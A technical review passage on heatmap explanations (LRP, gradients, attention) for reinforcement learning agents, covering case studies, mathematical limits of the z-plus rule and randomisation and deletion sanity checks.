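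The trained agent also sometimes got stuck late in a game. After losing a ball, it pushed the paddle against the right-hand edge and kept choosing "right" instead of launching a new ball. Because the screen stopped changing, the network kept producing the same output, and only a random action could restart play. Relevance on the paddle peaked about ten steps before the deadlock and then fell to almost nothing. The screens and actions are enough to prove that the agent was stuck, without the heatmap. The researchers attribute the failure to too little training on nearly empty walls, but neither the heatmap nor the recording can confirm this.

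### Sorting thousands of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find unusual strategies without inspecting every relevance map by eye. SpRAy shrinks each map, typically to 20 by 20 cells, and links it to the few maps most similar to it. It then calculates the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from these links. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups of maps with no links between them.

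Suppose four maps are linked in two separate pairs. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Adding one link between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, with a single zero because all four maps are now connected. Real maps seldom separate completely, so an analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the maps into groups, and a person decides what each group means.

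SpRAy's clearest successes are with image classifiers. It sorted one older type of classifier's maps for "horse" into four groups. In two of them, relevance centred on a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a picture of a car made the classifier detect one. In a deep network, SpRAy found a group of "aeroplane" maps with strong relevance on the borders added to make the pictures square. Inspection by eye had missed this. Filling the borders with random noise lowered the aeroplane score, as expected if the network relied on plain, sky-like edges.

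Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of play from each game. The Breakout maps formed two or three groups, mainly an early phase with the wall mostly intact and a late phase with the ball above it. The Pinball maps formed three, one for the right-hand pipe and two for the ball's high and low positions near the left-hand pipe. These groups match phases the researchers had already seen, so SpRAy didn't uncover a new strategy. Because neighbouring frames look alike, almost any agent's maps would show some grouping by time. The researchers edited pictures to check their claims about the classifiers, but they report no similar edits to the game screens.

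### Finding mistakes in the code

Heatmaps can also help programmers find faults in an agent. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, used guided backpropagation while building agents for Seaquest and Breakout. One network with separate streams for state value and advantage scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as many as a standard attention network, so its score did not reveal a problem. But the gradients in its state-value stream were strong and chaotic. The researchers traced this to two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams.

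In another agent, no gradient reached the input. Checking one layer at a time showed that learning stopped at the network's bidirectional layers, and the agent began to learn once LSTM layers replaced them. These are among the best-confirmed uses of heatmaps on agents, because a programmer can find the error in the code, or replace the suspect layer and see whether training improves. The paper doesn't report how often there were false alarms, where a correct network produced a chaotic map.

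Rosynski and colleagues also suggest using heatmaps as an early sign of learning. Their modified version of Grad-CAM gave readable highlights on a Seaquest agent after 325 episodes, whereas the agent's rewards showed progress only after about 1,500. But the same method gave no visible highlights for the well-trained version of that agent, so a blank map could mean either that training had failed or that it had gone very well.

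The researchers' claims about strategy have less support. One Seaquest agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot at whatever appeared to its left or right. The gradients were strong on fish at that depth and weak on the others, so the researchers inferred that the agent had memorised a routine and would cope badly if the fish behaved differently. They didn't test this by changing the fish's behaviour. The weak gradients might only mean that distant fish posed no immediate danger. The researchers also checked whether Grad-CAM, which can explain a particular action, highlighted the fish that the agent was avoiding or targeting, and found no sign that it did.

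### Cars, robots and factories

More recent reports cover policies with practical uses, and some report counts instead of a few chosen pictures. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents trained to drive in simulations of recorded Waymo traffic. All three had the same network, whose attention module spreads its weight over 280 inputs describing the car, other road users, the road, traffic lights and the planned route. The basic agent's reward penalised only collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The minimal agent's reward added an incentive to follow the route, and the complete agent's also covered comfort, speed and time to collision.

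The planned route received 7.1% of the attention weight in the basic agent, 33.5% in the minimal agent and 16.4% in the complete one. The researchers inferred that the reward determines which parts of the scene the network prioritises. But they analysed only one agent per reward, so the differences may partly be variation between training runs. Using the same random seed for all three doesn't remove that problem, because training diverges once the rewards differ. The basic agent's figure also comes from just three drives. Attention does not simply follow the incentive, since the complete agent had the same route incentive as the minimal one but put about half as much weight on the route.

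They also report that the complete agent shows "vigilance", giving other road users more weight than the minimal agent does even when no collision is near. This held in 16 of 26 scenarios. A fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 26 tosses about one time in six. Their reported average gap of 151% covers only those 16 scenarios.

More convincingly, the complete agent's attention to other road users tended to rise with the risk of collision. Within a drive, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.29 across the 31 scenarios where risk varied enough to calculate it. Pooling the moments from every drive gave only 0.09, partly because drives differ in their usual levels of risk and attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues don't claim that the attention weights explain the agent's driving, and they ran no experiment that could show this.

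*ScaffoldNav* (2026) studied a policy that follows written directions through buildings, and compared it with a version trained without extra supervision about the layout. Over 768 replayed turns, the full policy put more attention than the other version on words about direction and passage in 68% of turns, and on connecting regions of the image in 74%. Both versions received identical inputs, and counting every replayed turn avoids showing only flattering examples. However, the replays came from the training data, and the counts show only that attention differed, which may not be why one version navigates better.

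Other papers rely on a few pictures. *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention* (2026) shows two frames in which attention falls on open doorways, on the floor in front of a wall corner and at the foot of a staircase. It offers the hypothesis that the network combines such details into an implicit map, and two frames could hardly support a stronger claim. *WorldGuide* is much less cautious. It treats its attention maps as an explanation of why its robot policy generalises well to new scenes and tasks, but does not compare them with maps from a policy that generalises badly.

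Industrial controllers often take only a few measurements as input, so researchers can vary the inputs directly. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for a compressed-air system, for example by testing the policy at several pressures while the forecast demand rises. It combines these tests with gradients and SHAP, a method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. It doesn't use LRP or attention, but its design would work with either, since the tests measure the policy's response independently of the importance scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) describes LRP as a candidate for explaining a scheduling agent, but warns that many explanation methods made for reinforcement learning don't suit real-world settings.

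### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey and colleagues measured how often researchers check what they infer from heatmaps. They searched 90 papers that cited the work introducing four kinds of heatmap, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained the agent's behaviour, and only three had further experimental support.

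| Kind of heatmap | Claims | Explained behaviour | Had further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object-based | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Two of the three supported claims come from Annasamy and Sycara, who tested them by altering the games. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent passed by without eating it. They also inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues made the third claim, that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran the agent several times, and it died mainly of suffocation.

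The survey reflects the literature around 2019, and its search did not target LRP papers, so it doesn't show how often claims based on LRP were tested. One paper by Yang and colleagues made 17 of the 46 claims, and all nine attention claims came from two papers, one by Mott and colleagues and one by Nikulin and colleagues. Two of the 11 papers tested at least one of their claims. Mott and colleagues checked that their agent could play without its weakest attention weights, but this did not test specific claims, such as the claim that the agent dodges when a bullet reaches certain places, called "trip-wires".

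The other 43 claims were not tested, so nobody knows how many are true. Case reports can establish that a behaviour exists, as the Pinball recording does, and suggest causes that nobody had considered. But they can't show how often heatmaps lead to correct conclusions, because researchers choose which agents and frames to present and have little reason to publish heatmaps that revealed nothing useful.

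Atrey and colleagues object to how researchers word their claims as well as to the lack of tests. Words such as "aiming" have no agreed measure, so viewers must interpret the maps themselves. The problem persists in newer work. *Structured Representation Learning with Locally Linear Embeddings and Adaptive Feature Fusion* (2026) describes the attention of a robot arm's policy at the start of a task as sharply focused on one set of features in the main text, but as "broadly distributed" in the caption.

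For some claims, it is also hard to think of a result that would prove them wrong. One paper reported that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Yang and colleagues wrote that their Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" because the highlights moved from the cars to the mileage board when the agent had only 13 cars left to pass. A testable version would be that the number on the board changes how the agent drives, which a researcher could check by altering the number and leaving the cars alone.

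When a heatmap highlights the ball, the network may have learned a pattern of pixels that no person would name, rather than a concept of a ball. Viewers tend to assume it has the concept because people understand games in terms of objects and their purposes. For the same reason, they tend to assume that highlights on both the ball and a tunnel mean the network is aiming the ball at the tunnel.

Deciding in advance what to measure leaves less room for such readings. *OGAM* (2026), a method for monitoring robot policies, weights attention by its influence on the predicted action and sums it over each object in the scene. At every decision, it compares the total for the objects named in the instruction with the total for the strongest competing object. Two people analyzing the same run this way will get the same numbers, though the numbers don't prove that the robot used the highlighted objects.

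## What the mathematics guarantees and what it rules out

Unlike a case report on a single agent, a proof about a heatmap method applies to every network that meets its conditions. The proofs about LRP are mostly discouraging. Almost any heatmap can satisfy conservation. The z-plus rule produces some of the clearest heatmaps, but it tends to erase whatever distinguishes one action from another.

### How little conservation rules out

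An Atari agent's input consists of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, and conservation constrains only the sum of their relevances. An analyst could choose 28,223 of the relevances freely and use the last one to balance the sum. Requiring the same sum in every layer adds little, because each extra equation constrains only that layer's sum.

When Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, they acknowledged that relevance scores can sum to the output and still have the wrong sign. In their counterexample, a linear classifier's output is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If the terms are 5 and −3, the output is 2 and the inputs receive 1.25 and 0.75, so the input that lowered the output gets positive relevance. They suggested also requiring that, when a neuron's relevance and the sum of the contributions to it are both positive, a larger positive contribution should never receive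 less relevance than a smaller one. Dividing the relevance equally satisfies this constraint, and so does giving it all to the largest contributor.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also preserve a total. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Its scores add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input, has a similar property. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, these methods and LRP all preserve a total but distribute it differently.

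Relevance maps with the same total can rank the inputs in opposite orders. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, for inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because only the smaller input limits the output. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives (0.5, 0.5). They considered the choice between these two results somewhat subjective. A ReLU network can compute the same function as ½[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]. For that network, z-plus gives (0.25, 0.75), which also adds up to 1 but puts most of the relevance on the input that doesn't limit the output.

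Preserving a total relative to a baseline does guarantee that a feature gets a nonzero score if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the output differs too. Gradients fail this test. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero even though the output differs from its value at the baseline x = 0. Whether LRP avoids this problem, as Sundararajan and colleagues say it does, depends on the propagation rule. The basic rule also gives x a score of zero at x = 2, because the hidden neuron is off and the whole output comes from the bias of 1.

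### Two networks that compute the same function

The earlier example ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂), where x₂ gets relevance without affecting the output, equals x₁ for non-negative inputs. A shorter network can compute the same function by passing x₁ through. At (1, 3) both networks output 1. In the longer network, z-plus divides this output in proportion to the inputs' contributions to the first ReLU, which are 1 and 3, so x₁ gets 0.25 and x₂ gets 0.75.

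| Rule | Network that passes x₁ through | Network that adds and subtracts x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Basic | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The discrepancy can come arbitrarily close to the whole output. For example, ReLU(x₁ + 33x₂) − ReLU(33x₂) still equals x₁, but the z-plus rule assigns 99% of the relevance to x₂.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a method should give identical maps for networks with identical outputs, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Training can reach different weights for the same function depending on where it starts, and they argue that this shouldn't affect the explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) lists LRP among the methods that fail this requirement. The z-plus rule does fail it, but the basic rule satisfies it in ReLU networks, because there it equals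 the gradient times the input, and the gradient depends only on the function.

The z-plus map is wrong about the longer network's computation as well as its function. It shows x₂ as the main support for the output, but x₂ adds 3 in one place and takes away 3 in another. A heatmap that reflected how the network computes its output would show both contributions.

The example also applies to comparisons between actions. Suppose Q(left) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and Q(right) = ReLU(x₂), where x₁ measures an opportunity on the left and x₂ is the score display. The agent prefers left by exactly x₁, but when z-plus is applied to the difference between the Q-values, it still assigns three quarters of the relevance to the display. Subtracting one output from the other removes their shared contributions from the explanation only if the propagation rule lets positive and negative contributions cancel.

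*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows the effect in VGG-19, a large image classifier, with some regions of the image disconnected from the output being explained. Adding a linear layer with neurons whose responses to those regions cancel leaves every output unchanged, but the z-plus maps then place nearly all their relevance on the disconnected regions. This network was built to produce misleading maps, so the result doesn't show how much cancellation ordinary training produces in classifiers or agents.

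### What deep Taylor decomposition leaves open

Deep Taylor decomposition derives each rule by comparing a layer's input with an alternative input, called a root point. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* proves that this derivation does not settle which rule to use. If the root points stay fixed when the activations change slightly, the resulting map has much the same form as the gradient times the input. If the root points move with the activations, as they do for z-plus, the theory can justify any map.

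This freedom comes from applying the expansion layer by layer. Each step needs the slope of the relevance in the layer above, which depends on how that layer's root point moves when its activations change. The theory lets the analyst choose this movement to produce any desired slope. Deep Taylor decomposition has no uniqueness result comparable to that for Shapley values, which are the only scores that satisfy a particular set of four axioms.

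A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network also requires the root point to lie in the input's linear region, which is the surrounding set of inputs over which the gradient is constant. Outside that region, other neurons switch on or off, and the error has no bound. The usual shortcut for computing deep Taylor maps doesn't check whether the root point is inside the region. In a small fully connected network, the study found root points outside it for a substantial number of inputs. The derivation is therefore poor evidence that the z-plus rule produces useful maps, although it still could.

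### Why z-plus maps lose track of the output

Sixt and colleagues proved a more specific limit. At each layer, the z-plus rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix whose entries give the share of each upper neuron's relevance that goes to each lower neuron. The entries are non-negative, and each column sums to 1 because relevance is conserved. The final map is the product of these matrices applied to the chosen output.

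Suppose every layer has two neurons and the matrix [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]], so each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron below it and 40% to the other. The table shows how two opposite starting vectors change from layer to layer.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on neuron 1 | All relevance starts on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
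| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, a viewer couldn't tell the two maps apart. The product of the matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix turns any relevance it receives into the same pattern, multiplied by some number. The layers near the output can then change only the map's size and sign, and scaling the colours removes differences in size.

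The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices, of limited size, that converges to a limit. It excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. Non-negative columns are at right angles when the two upper neurons they represent send relevance to no common lower neuron. The proof tracks the cone formed by the columns. Each multiplication replaces the columns with mixtures of the old ones, so the new cone lies within the old one, and under these conditions it shrinks to a line.

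Real networks have few layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. With 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.6 and 0.4, three layers turn (1, 0) into (0.756, 0.244), which is still easy to distinguish from (0.244, 0.756), the result of starting with (0, 1). Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16 and found that they converged exponentially, to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only a little.

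Convolutional layers converge more slowly across the image because each filter mixes only neighbouring locations. With single-cell filters, each location converges separately. The proportions among its feature maps become fixed, but its amount of relevance can still vary. Larger, overlapping filters gradually mix the locations as well.

Sixt and colleagues tested this with 200 images on three classifiers, which were a small network, VGG-16, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with residual connections. On VGG-16, they compared the map for each image's correct class with the map for a random class. The similarity was very close to 1, which means identical, for methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On one image, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were practically the same, though they should have differed.

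They also replaced the relevance at the top with random vectors and traced these back. The results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction) under every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, a common setting, converged too. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

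Negative shares can prevent convergence. If the matrix is [[1.2, −0.2], [−0.2, 1.2]], the columns still add up to 1, but three layers turn (1, 0) into (1.872, −0.872). The two starting vectors move further apart, but the map fills with large positive and negative values that nearly cancel, which can make it noisy. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate but allows each to feed into the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked that exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that they had found the cause of convergence.

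Using different rules at different depths helps only partly. With the basic rule in VGG-16's dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in its convolutional layers, changes in the top layers did affect the maps, but mostly by brightening or dimming regions without altering their fine detail. On ResNet-50, the mixture didn't prevent convergence across the whole image.

### How far the theorem reaches a game-playing agent

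Sixt and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning agents, but their small classifier had four convolutional and two dense layers, only one convolutional layer more than a standard DQN. Under the z-plus rule, random relevance vectors propagated back through this classifier converged to a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, so convergence doesn't require a very deep network.

In convolutional layers they compared the vectors separately at each location, so a similarity near 1 means only that the proportions among the feature maps hardly depend on the output being explained. Relevance could still move from one side of the screen to the other, which is the most important thing a heatmap could show someone watching a game.

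Whether the heatmap changes with the action being explained depends largely on the dense layers, where a DQN separates its actions. All actions use the same hidden neurons, but with different weights. Suppose one hidden neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the left half of the screen and another passes 40%. The action "left" gets 70% of its positive contributions from the first neuron and 30% from the second, while "right" does the reverse. The left half of the screen then receives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the relevance for going left and 46% for going right. The two heatmaps are nearly alike even though the actions use the neurons very differently.

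Similar maps for two actions are therefore ambiguous. The agent may value both actions for the same reasons, for example when the state's value makes up most of each Q-value, or the z-plus rule may have averaged away a real difference.

LRP-argmax avoids some of this averaging in the upper convolutional layers. Its columns there have a single nonzero entry and are often at right angles to each other, so the theorem doesn't imply that those layers converge. But LRP-argmax still uses z-plus in the dense layers, so differences between actions can disappear before the argmax steps begin.

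The basic rule would suit those dense layers better, as it does in classifiers. If a DQN behaved like VGG-16, the map could then show which region of the screen favoured an action, but its finer detail would still be barely specific to that action.

### Why the maps look convincing anyway

The rank-one theorem doesn't explain why z-plus maps look sensible. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) point out that z-plus, guided backpropagation and several related rules all discard negative terms during the backward pass, and they argue that this makes a map resemble the input.

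An input of (1, 0) to four hidden neurons with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) activates only the first two, because a ReLU neuron without a bias is active only when the dot product of its weights and the input is positive. The weights of the two active neurons add up to (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the input. If the output were one active neuron's value minus the other's, the ordinary gradient would be (0, 2) or (0, −2), at right angles to the input, but removing negative terms prevents this.

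Zheng and colleagues prove that a relevance map approximates the input in a network with one large hidden layer and random weights spread evenly in all directions. A second theorem extends the idea to deeper networks. If the relevance at a hidden layer resembles that layer's activations, the map below it resembles the input at least as closely as it would if the relevance were random. The second theorem requires weight vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, a condition that large random layers nearly satisfy and trained layers satisfy less well.

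In their tests on VGG-16, the maps resembled the input more closely when more layers used these rules, and when the weights were random rather than trained. Maps of the trained network kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it. The researchers attribute this loss to the background not activating the higher neurons.

Alignment would explain three observations. The maps look plausible because they resemble the picture. Randomising the upper layers hardly changes them, because random weights also align with the input. They do well in deletion tests because bright pixels feed many active neurons, so removing those pixels disrupts almost any output. If this account is right, a map can do well in a deletion test but explain very little about why the network preferred one output over another. This is a particular concern for Atari agents, since a map that merely resembled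 the frame would already pick out the few objects that matter to the game.

Zheng and colleagues present their account as better than the rank-one theorem. They removed most of the weights rather than randomising them, keeping 0.25% of the input neurons in a dense layer and one row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, whereas on their reading of the theorem, changes to the top layers should make no difference. But removing that many connections can produce columns of zeros or columns with no overlap, which the theorem excludes. The two accounts seem compatible, since the theorem explains why maps for different outputs become alike and Zheng and colleagues explain what those maps come to look like.

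The experiment is stronger evidence against simply equating these maps with the input, since some changes to the weights alter them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps display the information a network uses, not a score for each pixel's importance. This conclusion fits the trained classifier reasonably well but the random one poorly, because the random classifier's maps display the picture even more completely although it has learned nothing.

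### When a map is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for moderately rich classes of models such as those neural networks easily form. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. It is linear if its map for a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

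For example, the functions x and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 6) both equal 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. But raising x slightly above 2 increases the first and decreases the second, which peaks at x = 1.5.

| Method | Score of x for the function x | Score of x for ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, baseline 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z-plus | 2 | 2 |
| Basic rule | 2 | −4 |

Completeness forces the score to be 2 in both cases, so the score alone can't establish whether raising x would increase the output. Scores may still be informative about a particular network. For example, if an analyst already knew that the function was close to a straight line, a score of 2 would be good evidence that raising x would increase the output.

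The theorems don't cover LRP in general. They assume that a method's map depends only on the function being explained, but z-plus can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Z-plus also isn't linear, since subtracting the maps of two actions can give a different result from explaining the difference between their Q-values, as in the small network used earlier to introduce LRP. The theorems don't cover attention heatmaps either, because softmax weights add up to 1 whatever the network's output is.

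The basic rule comes closer to meeting the conditions. In a ReLU network it is linear, because gradients are, but it is complete only when the biases don't make the scores add up to the wrong total. Without biases it is complete relative to an input of zeros, but such networks can't represent the bend at x = 1.5, so they may not be a rich enough class for the theorems to apply. Dividing a basic-rule score by a nonzero input also recovers the gradient, which predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change.

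The theorems do not cover z-plus, but it gives the same uninformative pair of scores as the methods they do cover. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know about a model, and they found that running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then outperform more complex methods. For example, to learn whether an agent would still go left if the ball were further to the right, one can move the ball and compare the Q-values.

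## Computational tests of whether heatmaps follow the network

The rank-one theorem describes how z-plus maps behave as the number of layers grows, but a DQN has only five layers, so researchers have to measure how much its maps depend on what it learned. They can do this without a human judge in two ways. In one kind of test, they scramble the network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes. In the other, they remove parts of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them and check whether the output changes.

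### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the parameter randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They drew a heatmap for a trained image classifier, replaced its learned weights with random ones, and drew the heatmap again for the same image. A random network has learned nothing, so if the two heatmaps match, neither shows what the trained network learned. In the cascading version, they started with the output layer and randomised one more layer at a time down to the input. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the rest intact.

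The result depends on the similarity measure. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels. If three pixels score (5, −3, 1) before randomisation and (−5, 3, −1) after, the correlation is −1 when the signs are kept and 1 when absolute values are used. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches by their averages, variances and covariance, and a third measure compares the directions of edges in the two maps.

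On Inception v3, a large image classifier, gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they were included.

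Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the picture itself, so a bird's outline stays visible even when the gradients are random. The basic LRP rule gives the same map in a ReLU network, so it has the same problem. On an Atari screen with a black background stored as zeros, such a map can highlight only the objects, whatever the network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. For some methods, the heatmaps and the edge detector's output were strikingly similar. In another test, they trained a classifier on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted the digits in a way that would look sensible to a viewer.

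A method that fails such a test has a serious problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them all and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

### The check on LRP-argmax

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) ran the cascading test on LRP-argmax with a DQN that played Pacman. They used a stream of 1,000 states, randomised the layers from the output down, and averaged three similarity measures after each step. Random weights can reverse a map's sign, so they compared each new map with both the original and its inverse and kept the higher similarity.

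The maps depended on the learned weights, but they reflected the two dense layers too little. Huber and colleagues concluded that the maps do not discriminate between actions. This is a serious limitation, because a DQN separates its actions in the dense layers.

SSIM stayed relatively high throughout, which they attributed to the many zeros the maps shared. If two maps each highlight 5% of the screen, at least 90% of the screen is blank in both, even if the highlights don't overlap. The other measures showed the same trend across layers, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this artefact.

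The test covered one game, and neighbouring states in a stream look alike. It also didn't directly compare the maps for two actions, as Sixt and colleagues had done for two classes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite image classifiers, includes such a comparison, called Random Logit. For a DQN, one could compare the maps for "left" and "right" in states where the two Q-values differ clearly.

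### Why randomising from the top can mislead

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two tests of heatmaps. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did badly in the randomisation test, but they did better than gradient methods when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured the drop in the classifier's output. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP and so had a stake in the answer, but their main arguments are mathematical and don't depend on trusting them.

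First, a program that coloured pixels at random, without using the network, would get an almost perfect score, because SSIM contains the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero when both are random and unrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so gradient maps may do well in the test partly because they are noisy.

The second argument is that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of sky, the upper layers can't use it, and the patch should stay blank in the map. Strong activations also tend to dominate the random layers above them. If one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution when the weights are random.

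When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a 34-layer classifier with residual connections, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The relevance map hardly changed either, which was correct because the network still behaved much as before. They concluded that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but can't rank the methods that pass.

This somewhat weakens the case against LRP-argmax. A standard DQN has no residual connections, but its convolutional layers may respond strongly to bright objects on a dark screen, and random dense layers would still send much of the relevance to those objects. A faithful method might therefore produce part of the similarity that Huber and colleagues measured.

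The maps may still fail to tell actions apart, however. "Left" and "right" use the same hidden neurons and differ only in the weights and bias of the output layer, so explaining "right" instead of "left" amounts to replacing one set of output weights with another. If replacing those weights with random ones barely changes the map, switching actions is unlikely to change it much either. That is a good reason not to use an LRP-argmax map to explain why the agent preferred one action, even though the test can't show how much of the similarity between maps is due to the method.

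### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two modified versions of the randomisation test. The smooth version averages the maps from about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises from the input upwards, so that strong activations from trained lower layers can't carry over. In tests on VGG-16, averaging made gradient maps look worse and barely affected z-plus maps. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explained only part of the difference.

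The efficient version replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of entropy, or how evenly a map's scores are spread across bins. It calculates how much the entropy rises after the whole network is randomized. This changed the rankings considerably and moved guided backpropagation above the plain gradient. But in some settings, maps made of random numbers ranked above the LRP epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image). The margins were small, but a test of faithfulness shouldn't rank random numbers above any serious method.

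Hedström and colleagues also scored each version of the test for consistency, where 1 is perfect. The efficient version scored up to 0.14 higher than the original on handwritten digits, but all three versions scored about 0.65 for one group of methods on VGG-16. The heatmaps from every method they tested, including two forms of LRP, changed to some extent when the network became random, so every method passed the yes-or-no test.

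Later work has used the original test more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascading version but omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic.

The result of such a test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps highlighted the correct object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test, where most images have a single main object that any method is likely to highlight. A similar test for agents would train two policies on the same screens with different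 rewards, so that each needed a different object. The hint-pixel agents of Greydanus and colleagues came close to this design.

### Removing what the heatmap marks

A deletion test changes the image instead of the network, removing the highest-scoring pixels or patches first and recording the output after each step. If the output starts at 10 and falls to 4, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 3.4. If another heatmap's order gives 10, 9, 7, 3 and 0, the average is 5.8, so the first heatmap's order removed the important parts sooner. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a higher average is better.

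For a DQN, the tester must also decide which output to measure. Removing the score display may lower every Q-value by the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice of action. A heatmap that marks the display would get credit for it if the test measures the change in Q-value, but not if it measures the change in advantage.

Huber and colleagues' Atari benchmark compared five perturbation methods on DQN agents for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Occlusion sensitivity covers square patches of the frame with one colour. Noise sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. RISE covers the frame with many random masks, and LIME divides the frame into segments and fits a simple model to the effects of hiding them. SARFA, from Puri and colleagues, isolates the effect on the chosen action.

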